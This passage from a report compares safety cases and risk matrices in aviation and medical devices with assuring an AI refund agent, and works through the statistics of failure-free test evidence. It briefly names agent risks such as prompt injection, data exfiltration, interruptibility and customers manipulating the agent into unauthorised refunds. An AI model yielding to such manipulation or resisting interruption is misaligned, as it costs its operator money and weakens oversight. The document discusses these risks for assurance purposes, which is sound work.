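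*From Skepticism to Understanding* rejects the idea that the Overarching Properties have to be compatible with checklist-based compliance. That freedom makes them attractive for new technology but creates more work for assessors, who can't rely on a checklist. In *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, Holloway (2019) says his explanation is not official guidance and may not reflect the unanimous view of the working group that produced the properties.

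### Air traffic safety cases

European air traffic management starts with a safety argument. Under EU Regulation 2017/373, an air traffic services provider that changes its system must supply a "complete, documented and valid argument" that its safety criteria are valid, will be met and will continue to be met. The change might be a new radar display, a different procedure or a redesigned block of airspace.

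Eurocontrol, the European air navigation organisation, had already made safety cases familiar. Its *Safety Case Development Manual* sets out a common structure in which the provider argues that it has specified the change to be safe, has implemented it as specified, can introduce it safely, and will keep checking it in service.

In January 2002, European states cut the minimum vertical distance between aircraft at high altitudes from 2,000 to 1,000 feet. Before the change, Eurocontrol wrote a safety case that had to cover the accuracy of altimeters, the training of controllers and pilots, and the switch from one rule to the other. The target for collisions caused by technical height-keeping errors was no more than 2.5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. Nobody could establish a rate that low by counting collisions, so Eurocontrol measured how accurately aircraft held their heights and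 calculated the risk.

Local conditions probably explain much of the contrast with aircraft software. An aircraft maker can certify one design and sell hundreds of copies, while the safety of a control centre depends on its own traffic, procedures and staff. A standard list would miss many of those details. A control centre's software can still be assessed against objective tables, because DO-178C has a companion for ground systems, DO-278A, which Holloway and Graydon describe as very similar. The safety argument covers the whole change, and the tables supply evidence about the software within it.

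### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review*, a 2009 report for the government by the senior barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot air duct, and that this danger had been part of the design for many years.

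A safety case for the Nimrod fleet should have caught the fire hazard from the duct. BAE Systems carried out most of the analysis between 2001 and 2005, a Ministry of Defence team was responsible for the project, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and had not told its customer the extent of these gaps at the meeting to accept the work. The analysts had listed the duct fire hazard but wrongly rated it tolerable. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading the BAE Systems reports.

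Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The people writing the safety case were documenting a conclusion they already held, which is the danger Leveson raises in her objection to such cases.

The Nimrod case shows that an argument can look complete to people who haven't read it. It is weaker evidence against using arguments at all, because much of the work was a hazard log, which is a kind of table. Anyone who had counted the log's open rows would have seen that the work was unfinished. But a well-kept matrix could have contained the same mistaken rating for the duct, with nothing to mark it as wrong. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", make them shorter and involve the people who operated the aircraft.

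### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor activated software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but without the faulty sensor reading that could cause an activation. Those pilots therefore didn't face the many alerts that the crews of both accident flights faced.

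Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee reached a similar conclusion about the Lion Air crash. The assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. Because of those assumptions and an incomplete review of the effects in the cockpit, Boeing considered it acceptable for MCAS to rely on one sensor, and the design met all certification requirements.

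Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the aircraft's horizontal stabiliser, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A joint review by the FAA, NASA and aviation authorities from several other countries found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Separate groups had each received only fragments of information about MCAS, so they had difficulty seeing how it would affect the whole aircraft.

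These findings show the gap between correctness and safety that Holloway and Graydon describe. The software responded to the bad reading as Boeing had designed it to, and more testing against its requirements would have produced more evidence of this. The mistake was in the assumption about pilots, which affected both the severity rating and the decision to use one sensor.

The crashes don't show that DO-178C's tables caused the failure, since those tables don't set the severity of a hazard. The crashes also don't show that a safety case would have prevented the failure. A written argument would have needed a claim such as "pilots will recognise an unintended activation within a few seconds", and an assessor could have asked for realistic tests. But people can overlook a claim even when it is easy to see, as they did with Nimrod's duct. The 2020 report by the US House Committee on Transportation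 and Infrastructure also found commercial pressure, concealment by Boeing and weak oversight by the FAA, which a different kind of assurance document would not have fixed.

### Aviation's rules for machine learning

Existing standards assume that engineers write requirements and turn them into code. In *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) write that machine learning developers instead infer a function from data. The European regulator is working to accommodate this difference, and European industry standards bodies are doing so separately with American partners.

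EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, divides AI in aviation by its relationship with the people using it:

- **Level 0:** AI gathers or analyses information, with no direct contact with users and no link to decisions.
- **Level 1:** AI assists a person.
- **Level 2:** AI takes decisions or actions under human oversight.
- **Level 3:** AI operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

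EASA's levels grade how much a system does by itself, while DO-178C's lettered software levels grade the harm from a failure and run in the opposite direction. An agent that issues $60 refunds with nobody watching would resemble Level 3, even though its mistakes cost little.

In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal aims to prepare for Levels 1 and 2 and covers supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports plans for a second proposal in 2026, which would apply the general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation.

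EASA's guidance covers more than its proposed rules. A draft of its third concept paper, released in June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, adds Level 3 and techniques such as reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). The draft comes closer than EASA's other documents to covering a system that pursues a goal by itself, but it is still guidance under development, not a certification requirement.

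The industry standard has two numbers, ARP6983 from SAE International and ED-324 from the European standards body EUROCAE. Their joint committee formed in 2019 and first produced a document on gaps in existing standards, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft of the standard in August 2025. At that time, Jahn (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication.

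According to The Air Current, the first version of the standard will apply only to *frozen* models, which stop learning before they enter service, and only to those developed through supervised learning. A model trained on labelled photographs to identify runway signs would fit. EUROCAE's WG-114 lists a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027.

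Researchers have also tried applying DO-178C, unmodified, to machine learning. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that a team can satisfy the Level D objectives despite major incompatibilities. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) attempts Level C and examines 23 objectives from DO-178C and its companion for software tools. The developers met 14 directly. Another four concern testing the finished program, and the developers covered these by testing the model instead. They justified the remaining five through the design of the surrounding system.

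These results are encouraging for a small classifier with a fixed task, but they are the researchers' own assessments. The Level C study also omits objectives that its researchers considered unaffected by machine learning, such as those for planning and configuration management. A US government report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify such technology with confidence.

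### Conditions that agents lack

Reproducing the conditions that make DO-178C's tables useful would be much harder for a retailer than copying the standard's layout.

Aircraft software developers start from requirements that other engineers have already examined for safety. Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would not serve industries in which software developers usually write their own requirements. Companies that build agents often write their own, and they can't specify everything in advance. The retailer can state that refunds on an order must not exceed $200, but it can't list every story a customer might tell about a broken plate. EASA similarly says that learned behaviour may be difficult to describe fully by passing requirements down from the system to its parts.

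Tracing requirements to code also fails for a language model. A reviewer of the landing-gear program can point to the decision that sounds the warning, but nobody can point to which of a model's billions of numerical parameters implement the returns policy. Code coverage loses most of its value too, because the program that runs the model performs almost the same calculations whatever the customer writes. One polite message could exercise nearly every line of code, and a thousand fraudulent refund requests might then add nothing to the coverage score, even if the agent paid half of them.

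Stable versions are another condition. Configuration management under DO-178C lets a developer retrieve an old version and reproduce it exactly, and the authority knows which version it approved. The retailer rents its model from a vendor and can't rebuild it. If the vendor withdraws a version, the retailer may not be able to repeat an old test. An agent with memory can also change its behaviour while every version number stays the same. Frequent updates would take a lot of work to verify properly. Umer found that short development cycles increased verification work because the team had to repeat activities, even though it controlled its own code.

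Aviation can also draw on long service experience. The first edition of DO-178 appeared in 1982, and engineers have revised the guidance three times since. Agents lack that record, though they accumulate experience quickly. The refund agent completes 240,000 tasks a year. But if the vendor replaces the model every four months, each version handles only 80,000, and customers who want money will keep changing their methods. Long experience can also mislead, as the Nimrod's 30 years of service did.

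The payment check is much closer to aircraft software. Its rule is fixed, its code is short enough to trace, and the retailer controls the version, so a table of objectives would suit it well. According to EASA, an AI tool used in an aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check. By the same reasoning, the retailer needs less evidence about the model for any refund that the payment system can check by itself.

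## How medical device regulation uses assurance cases and risk files

Medical device makers start from a file much like the retailer's matrix. Since 2010, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also asked makers of infusion pumps for a structured argument that their pumps are safe. Infusion pumps therefore let us compare both forms on the same product.

### The risk file and the software standard

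The international standard ISO 14971 sets out how manufacturers should manage risk. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and *risk* combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The manufacturer states what the device is for and how people might misuse it, lists the hazards, and works out how each could harm a patient or user. It then estimates each risk and compares it with criteria set in advance. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer looks first for a safer design, then for a protective measure such as an alarm, and relies on warnings and training last. It must also check whether these measures create new hazards, judge the device's overall remaining risk, and keep collecting information once the device is in use.

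The records of this work form the *risk management file*. The FDA points out that the standard leaves the format open, but the manufacturer must be able to trace every hazard to its analysis, its controls, their verification and the remaining risk. A table is the obvious way to do that. Its rows begin with hazards, whereas those in the retailer's table begin with control objectives. The manufacturer must also check both that each control is in the finished device and that it reduces the risk.

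A companion standard, IEC 62304, covers the software. It puts software in Class C if a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, in Class B if the injury would not be serious, and in Class A if no injury is possible. Class C has the most requirements, including a detailed design for each unit of code. When assigning the class, the manufacturer has to assume that the software will fail, because there is no agreed way to estimate how likely that is. If the standard applied to the refund agent, 30,000 clean test tasks would not lower its class, but a payment check outside the model might.

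IEC 62304 also covers *software of unknown provenance*, meaning ready-made software that the manufacturer did not develop for the device. The manufacturer has to specify what it needs from this software, record the exact version and, for the higher safety classes, review the supplier's published list of faults. A rented language model fits the definition, but its vendor can't list its faults like ordinary bugs.

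### Why the FDA asked for an argument

An infusion pump delivers a drug or nutrient into a patient's body at a rate that a nurse or the patient enters. The FDA's *White Paper* (2010) counts about 56,000 adverse event reports involving these pumps from 2005 through 2009. Manufacturers recalled pumps 87 times in those years, and 14 of them were in the most serious class of recall, where death or serious harm is reasonably probable. According to the FDA's *Letter to Infusion Pump Manufacturers*, about 1% of the adverse event reports concerned deaths.

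US hospitals and other healthcare settings had an estimated two million or more infusion pumps in 2006. A report of harm involving a pump doesn't prove that the pump caused it, but the FDA found similar problems across manufacturers and types of pump, and traced many of them to design. One pump had a software fault called *key bounce*, in which a single key press sometimes registered as two, so that "0" became "00". The agency had been dealing with such failures one at a time, and conceded that this had not worked.

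In *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* (2009), Weinstock and Goodenough of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute list what an FDA reviewer received for critical software, including a hazard analysis, requirements, designs, test results and known faults. The reviewer had to work out how this evidence related to safety, so more documents would not necessarily have helped. Weinstock and Goodenough hoped that an explicit argument would make reviews faster and more consistent.

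A pump may be required to sound an alarm between 10 and 15 minutes before its battery runs out. Tests on old and new batteries could show that it does, but not that a nurse can hear the alarm on a noisy ward or that 10 minutes is long enough for her to arrive and plug the pump in. An assurance case includes separate claims about both alongside the requirement. Each row of a risk file starts with a hazard, so the hazard is less likely to be overlooked than in a list of requirements, but a row can still list the alarm without explaining why it is enough.

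### What the 2014 guidance recommends

The FDA published its final guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), more than four years after the draft. The guidance applies to the 510(k), the submission that most new pumps need before sale. In it, the manufacturer compares its pump with a *predicate*, a similar device already legally on the market. In 2010 the agency had planned to make its recommendations binding, but the 2014 guidance is nonbinding, so manufacturers can use another approach if it satisfies the law.

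The FDA recommends that pump manufacturers make a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, and lets them choose the notation. It defines the pump system to include the patient, the user, the network and the room. The case should address four hazards of the whole system: delivery errors, the wrong therapy, contamination, and injuries such as burns or air in the bloodstream. Eight tables list possible causes, such as kinked tubes and pets that damage the pump. These are examples, and the FDA expects manufacturers to look for more.

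Several recommendations came from its experience of reviewing earlier cases:

- A separate *confidence case* argues that the hazard analysis is complete.
- The manufacturer justifies the pass mark for each safety control.
- A trace links every hazardous situation to at least one control, and every control to its verification.

The case should also cover hazards that the controls themselves could create, for instance by acting too early or for too long.

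The trace closely resembles an ISO 14971 table, and the FDA encourages manufacturers to reuse their existing risk management work. Under this guidance, the safety case contains the matrix and adds the reasoning around it.

### Over-infusion in both forms

Suppose a new pump might suffer from key bounce. A row in its risk file, turned on its side, could look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
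| Hazard | The pump delivers too much of a drug |
| Cause | One press of "0" registers as two |
| Hazardous situation | A nurse enters 10 ml per hour and the pump runs at 100 |
| Harm | Overdose; with a strong painkiller, the patient could stop breathing |
| Controls | The software ignores a repeated signal from one key within 50 milliseconds; a drug library blocks rates above a set limit |
| Check that the controls are present | Code review; inspection of the released version |
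| Check that the controls work | 5,000 key presses without a double entry; the pump rejects every rate above the limit |
| Remaining risk | Acceptable |

The safety case could use the same controls in this argument:

- 1. In the wards for which the manufacturer sells the pump, key bounce does not lead to a harmful over-infusion.
- 1.1. The software removes bounce throughout the keypad's life. *Evidence:* 5,000 presses on new keypads and 5,000 on worn ones.
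- 1.2. The software keeps every digit the nurse meant to enter. *Evidence:* tests with nurses typing quickly.
- 1.3. If a bounce gets through, the drug library blocks any rate that would cause serious harm. *Evidence:* the limits for each drug and ward, with a pharmacist's review.

The row would pass even if the engineers had tested only new keypads. Worn contacts can bounce for longer, and the software would register a signal repeated after 60 milliseconds as a second keypress. A longer delay would filter out that signal, but it might also delete the second zero when a nurse quickly types 100, and the patient would get a tenth of the intended dose. The assurance case has a claim for each of these problems.

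The row also lists two controls as though both protected every patient. For a drug that some adults need at 120 ml per hour, the library has to allow 100, so the bounce software would be the only protection. Whoever writes claim 1.3 has to check the limits drug by drug.

Weinstock and Goodenough built a larger argument for an imaginary pump, which starts with the claim that the pump is safe and works down to keypad design and bounce. Part of their evidence is an error log that shows few or no bounce problems. This evidence is weak because staff can log only the errors they notice, and Weinstock and Goodenough warn that a history of few incidents is only indirect evidence of control. The FDA also distinguishes bounce from a user accidentally pressing a key twice. A person's second press usually comes much later than 50 milliseconds, so when it causes the same wrong rate, another control is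 needed, such as a screen where the nurse confirms the rate.

### What happened after the FDA asked

The FDA said manufacturers' early assurance cases for infusion pumps had not been particularly successful (Medtech Insight's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says*, 2010). Richard Chapman, who ran the branch that reviewed the pumps, later said that preparing the cases was slowing submissions (The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*). Industry speakers at an FDA workshop accepted that stricter rules might reduce recalls, but warned that the rules could also delay safer pumps.

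The FDA's pilot programme for safety cases covered 30 submissions between April 2010 and August 2012. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports that manufacturers took longer to answer the agency's questions, but more pumps gained clearance, fewer manufacturers withdrew, and FDA review time did not change significantly. These results are modestly encouraging about the submission process, though other measures the FDA was introducing at the same time, including inspections of all 20 registered manufacturers, may have contributed. The report gives no before-and-after figures for injuries, so the higher clearance rate could reflect better pumps or just better explanations of the same pumps.

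Estimates of the work needed to prepare an assurance case varied widely. The FDA first allowed 56 hours per case, one hour for each hazard in its draft guidance, and then doubled this to 112. *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2014) describes two replies from industry. One respondent estimated 560 hours for an experienced team. Another had informally surveyed manufacturers and reported an average of 12.83 person-months, with a maximum of 36. At 160 hours a month, that average is about 2,050 hours, or 18 times the FDA's revised estimate.

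Both sides may have been right, because they counted different work. The FDA left out hazard analysis and design reviews, which other rules already required, and declined to use the survey because it didn't define a month. A supporting document, *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), puts the cost of the work at $65 an hour, or $7,280 per submission. At the same rate, 560 hours would cost $36,400. A safety case will cost far more for a company that has to redo its hazard analysis than for one with a good risk file, which can expect to pay mainly for the argument.

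In 2017 the FDA stopped seeking separate paperwork approval for safety cases because its estimate for 510(k) submissions already included the work, but it kept the guidance (FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Safety Assurance Case* (2017)). A 2023 cover note updates the advice on software documents and leaves the recommendation for a safety case in place.

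### England's two clinical safety standards

In England, a health IT system needs a safety case from both its manufacturer, under the standard DCB0129, and the hospital, surgery or care provider that uses it, under DCB0160. Each has to keep a *hazard log*, which records hazards and their controls, and write a clinical safety case report based on it. Manufacturers also appoint a clinical safety officer. When NHS England assesses some suppliers' products, it asks for the log, the report and a risk management plan as evidence, according to its *Clinical Safety* page.

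The manufacturer of a prescribing system can show that a warning appears when a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy, but not that a particular hospital copied its old allergy records correctly or that its doctors read the warnings. The hospital's safety case has to cover those. If 300 of 60,000 allergy records were lost in the transfer, the affected patients would be at risk even if the manufacturer's case were entirely correct.

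The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018. NHS England consulted on revising them from 29 June to 11 September 2026 and has not yet settled the changes. Its background document, *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, explains that health and care bodies must for now "have regard to" the standards. Other official pages simplify this to "mandatory". Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow later versions to require compliance, including from IT suppliers.

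Before the consultation, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All of them wanted the requirements to stay mandatory, and none found another standard that could replace these two. They also wanted better enforcement and named AI governance as a gap. NHS England accepts that the standards do not adequately address the risks of AI.

### Doubts about safety cases in health care

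In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) reviewed safety case practice in six safety-critical industries. According to the Health Foundation's report on the study, *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*, the core of a safety case is usually an argument that the operator has identified the risks, put controls in place, and set up ways to monitor whether the controls keep working.

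Sujan and colleagues saw growing interest in safety cases for devices and health IT, but found their wider use in health care "largely unexplored and unsupported". Safety cases for whole services, such as a hospital ward, could encourage staff to look for risks before someone is hurt. In *The development of safety cases for healthcare services*, Sujan (2015) identifies as obstacles that health care is at a different stage in managing safety and that its regulators oversee it differently. Staff and regulators would need training, and the purpose of the safety case might have to change.

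The obstacles remained several years later. Sujan and Habli (2023), in *Changing the patient safety mindset*, support wider use of safety cases but describe the NHS version as narrowly focused on technology, with limited support from organisations. An offshore operator has engineers to write a safety case and a specialist regulator to challenge it. A small surgery that buys an AI receptionist may have neither, even if the law requires it to produce a safety case. Most companies that deploy agents are probably in a similar position to the surgery.

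### Planning changes in advance

A safety case or risk file describes one version of a device, but manufacturers of AI-enabled devices often want to retrain their models. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the regulator review certain changes before the manufacturer makes them. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. A plan has three parts, shown here for invented software that looks for bleeding on brain scans:

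| Part | What the manufacturer specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and its intended effect | Retrain the model to read images from a new make of scanner |
| Modification protocol | The data, retraining method, tests, pass marks and update procedure | 2,000 unseen scans; the model finds at least 92% of bleeds on the new scanner and loses no more than 1 point on old ones |
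| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and with the others | More hospitals can use the software; wrongly labelled scans could lead to missed bleeds |

If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can release the retrained model without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol and the model passes. The device must also keep its intended use, so the manufacturer couldn't use this plan to add tumour detection.

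This suits a manufacturer that trains its own model and decides when to update it, but the retailer does neither. Its vendor might replace the refund agent's language model with one that has different training data, a different design and new abilities, and the retailer couldn't describe these changes in advance. An impact assessment would be little better than a guess, because the new model could handle late returns more accurately but be easier to fool with a forged receipt.

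The retailer could still write the testing part of a plan: rerun the 30,000 tasks, repeat the known attacks, and keep the old model until the new one passes. With a replacement every four months, that means 90,000 test tasks a year, plus new attacks aimed at whatever the new model can do. If the vendor withdraws the old model before the new one passes, the retailer has to switch the agent off or run it without adequate evidence. A contract that guarantees an overlap of perhaps 90 days would reduce this problem. A change plan is much better suited to smaller changes that the retailer controls, such as adding a product category to the returns policy.

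### Regulators on generative and agentic software

Medical regulators have so far mostly applied existing device law to generative AI. In the US, whether software counts as a device depends on what its maker intends it to do, not on whether it contains a language model. Federal law excludes some software that advises clinicians if they can review the basis for its advice and don't have to rely mainly on that advice. A system that adjusted a pump's rate by itself would not be excluded.

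The FDA's digital health advisers discussed generative AI devices in November 2024 and generative AI mental health products a year later. They considered problems that also apply to agents, including answers that vary from one use to the next and foundation models that the device maker doesn't control.

NHS England issued guidance in April 2025 on *ambient scribes*, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical notes. The guidance expects suppliers and health organisations to follow DCB0129 and DCB0160, and treats products that use generative AI to summarise as likely medical devices. A doctor can correct a draft before signing it. If the software also ordered tests or changed prescriptions, an error could take effect before anyone read it, so the organisation's safety case would need a control that stops errors before they take effect.

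### What an agent's assurance can borrow

*Intended use* is the easiest idea to carry over. The FDA asks pump makers to state the patients, the setting and the route by which the drug enters the body, and the retailer's operating conditions serve the same purpose. But these conditions restrict an agent less reliably because an agent, unlike a pump, can take on unrelated tasks. A customer might get the refund agent to explain consumer law, even if the retailer has clearly defined its job.

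The retailer can also trace each hazard to a control and to two kinds of verification, as medical device makers do. For anything left to the model, however, the trace ends at test results rather than at a line of code.

DCB0129 and DCB0160 offer a useful way to divide the work among an agent's duty-holders. The retailer is both manufacturer and deployer, since it assembles the agent and then uses it. It is therefore solely responsible for the gap between the two safety cases, but it has no outside manufacturer to question its assumptions.

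Comparison with a predicate device works poorly for AI agents, because a new agent may have no close equivalent. An agent's previous version is a useful comparison only if somebody has shown that it was safe enough.

Surveillance after release may be the most valuable practice to copy. US manufacturers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt this time. The FDA says a fail-safe feature does not remove this duty, and it uses field reports to check whether the arguments in safety cases were valid. The retailer should likewise investigate every refund that the payment check blocks. Twelve blocked attempts in a month would lose the retailer no money, but they could show that customers had learned to manipulate the model and give the retailer grounds to reopen the agent's approval.

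The retailer would need to look for the remaining failures itself, because a customer who receives an undeserved $60 refund has no reason to report it. Hospitals, by contrast, have to report deaths and serious injuries involving a pump, and a patient's family may complain.

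## Setting the minimum evidence for a claim

The FDA asks pump makers to justify the pass mark for each safety control. The retailer needs a similar justification for the 30,000 clean test tasks in its matrix. A minimum evidence threshold has four parts, and the retailer has to set each of them:

- **Kind:** what sort of record counts. Settings and attempts to break the rule suit the $200 limit, while the model's judgement of late returns needs complete tasks that someone has scored.
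- **Amount:** how many tests, and how many failures among them.
- **Independence:** who designs, runs and scores the tests.
- **Age:** how old the evidence may be, and which changes make it out of date.

A strong result on one part of the minimum doesn't make up for a weak one on another. If an agent's own developers scored it on a million tasks, and the vendor has since replaced the model, the sample would be large enough but the evidence would be neither independent nor current.

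### What published agent schemes specify

Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), in *AGENTSAFE*, describe a governance framework from three IBM employees that puts more weight on measurement than most. Before release, the developer runs the agent through 50 to 100 scenarios based on its list of risks, and calculates six indicators:

| Indicator | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Prompt-injection block rate | Share of injected instructions that the guardrails stop |
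| Exfiltration detection recall | Share of actual data leaks that monitoring catches |
| Hallucination-to-action rate | How often the agent acts on something the model made up |
| Interruptibility success rate | How often an attempt to pause or stop the agent works in the agreed time |
| Differential impact | Whether the agent's choices disadvantage particular groups |
| Policy compliance | How often tool use follows the written rules, and how well software blocks the rest |

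The developer then combines the indicators into a Risk Coverage Score, which could hide a weak result in the same way as TAIP's average. Khan and colleagues set no pass mark for the score or for any indicator. Their only numerical target is an example in which a hospital's agent must stop unauthorised attempts to read patient records within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take 2,995 successful stops without a failure. If a developer divided 100 scenarios evenly among the six indicators, each would get about 17, and 17 clean results can't rule out a failure rate of 16% at the same confidence level.

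Among AGENTSAFE and the six schemes compared earlier, two set numeric requirements for the evidence itself. AGENTSAFE sets the number of scenarios, and AIUC-1 limits the age of the evidence by requiring quarterly tests. TAIP uses pass marks but leaves each organisation to choose them. None of the seven schemes specifies how many tests without a failure are needed to support a given failure rate.

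Guides to testing agents do specify an amount of evidence, but it is usually small. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests running an agent 10 to 50 times on a fixed task and requiring every run to succeed if the task is safety-critical. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, 50 trials without a failure leave an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate. At that rate, the refund agent would make about 1,160 bad refunds a month.

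*AgentAssay* (2026) adds a useful third verdict to pass and fail, for when the evidence is insufficient. In one of its examples, an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and is tested in 50 trials. If a pass requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 85%, the agent needs at least 48 successes. It fails with 37 or fewer, and from 38 to 47 the evidence is insufficient. Without the third verdict, a tester would have to call 45 successes a pass or a failure, although the result supports neither.

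Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, go further and calculate the minimum evidence from the failure rate that an organisation will tolerate. They work for Pheo, which makes the approval tool they describe. The tool lets an agent act alone once a person has approved enough of its actions in a row. A common rule requires ten approvals in a row, but that can't exclude a failure rate of 25.9%. An organisation that tolerates a failure rate of 10% needs 29 approvals in a row, rising to 59 for 5%, 149 for 2% and 598 for 0.5%.

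### The arithmetic for the refund agent

The retailer can use the same formula. If the agent makes an unauthorised refund in a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance of none in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run has only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

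For *p* = 1 in 10,000, the exact answer is 29,956 tasks. "Independent" means that the result of one task doesn't affect the chance of failure in another. The tasks also have to represent live work, and the retailer argues separately in its assurance case that they do.

A 95% confidence level means that the method has a 5% chance of wrongly passing an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit. It does not mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being safe. After 29,956 tasks without a failure, the best single estimate of the failure rate is well below the upper bound of 1 in 10,000.

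One unauthorised refund in the test raises the number of tasks required to about 47,400. The retailer should consider this before it starts, because a rule that allows no failures will reject many good agents. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a system whose true failure rate is about half the limit, and recommends planning for the risk of rejecting a good system as well as that of accepting a bad one. For a refund agent with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, the options would be:

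| Unauthorised refunds allowed in the test | Tasks required | Chance that this agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 31% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 39% |
| 12 | about 194,000 | 82% |

The retailer has to choose a row of this table in advance. Suppose it plans for 29,956 tasks, finds one bad refund, and only then decides to continue to 47,400. An agent exactly at the limit would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. *Physical AI* warns that these bounds don't allow a tester to decide whether to continue based on the results, although some statistical tests are designed for that.

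Fixing the agent after a failure and continuing the count is worse, because the earlier tasks tested a different agent. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on the damage a bad repair might do. A new instruction in the agent's prompt could stop one kind of bad refund and cause three others. So the count has to restart unless the retailer can show that the change affects nothing else.

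### 300 scenarios run 100 times each

Writing 30,000 different test tasks is expensive, so the retailer might write 300 scenarios and run each 100 times. This also gives 30,000 runs, but the evidence is much weaker. If the agent handles a torn receipt correctly once, it will probably do so again, and 99 more runs of that scenario provide little evidence about how it handles a gift bought by someone else.

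Statisticians measure this similarity with a *within-scenario correlation*, which is 0 if two runs of one scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if they always have the same result. The *design effect* is the factor by which the correlation reduces the useful size of the sample. With an assumed correlation of 0.1 and 100 runs per scenario:

$$1 + (100 - 1) \times 0.1 = 10.9$$

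Dividing 30,000 by 10.9 gives an effective sample of about 2,750 tasks, which raises the upper bound to about 1 in 920. The retailer wanted to show fewer than two bad refunds a month, but these results can't rule out 21. The adjustment is approximate because it was developed for analyzing averages, and this test produced a count of zero.

Repeating the same scenarios more times hardly helps, because with 300 scenarios and the same correlation, the effective sample can never exceed 3,000. Running 3,000 scenarios 10 times each keeps the total at 30,000 runs but raises the effective sample to about 15,800, which gives a bound of about 1 in 5,300.

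The retailer can't check the assumed correlation of 0.1 against its own clean test, because it would need to see whether failures cluster in a few scenarios or spread across many, and the test produced none. Correlations of 0 and 1 are both consistent with 30,000 clean results, so the bound could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. An older version of the agent that made some bad refunds could give a rough estimate of the correlation. So could a more common event in the same test, such as unnecessary escalation, but rare failures may cluster differently. Drawing a fresh task for every run avoids most of the problem.

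### What a low failure rate still allows

An agent that meets the claim can still make about two wrongful refunds a month. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one in any month is about 86%. Taneja and Weber give a similar warning about their own thresholds. An agent with a 0.5% failure rate that takes 1,000 unsupervised actions will fail five times on average and has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once. A manager who reads "below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence" may well expect no wrongful refunds at all, so the document should also give the expected number per month.

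The more claims an assessor accepts, the more false ones they can expect to accept. If 20 claims in a matrix were all barely false, tests at 95% confidence would pass one of them on average.

The conditions under which the evidence was collected matter too. Taneja and Weber's tool counts only actions that a person has approved, then lets the agent act without approval. If the reviewers were catching the bad actions, the clean record is partly due to them, and Taneja and Weber know of no way to separate the reviewers' contribution from the agent's using the record alone. For the same reason, the retailer couldn't cite a good record on manager-approved large refunds to argue that the agent should issue them alone.

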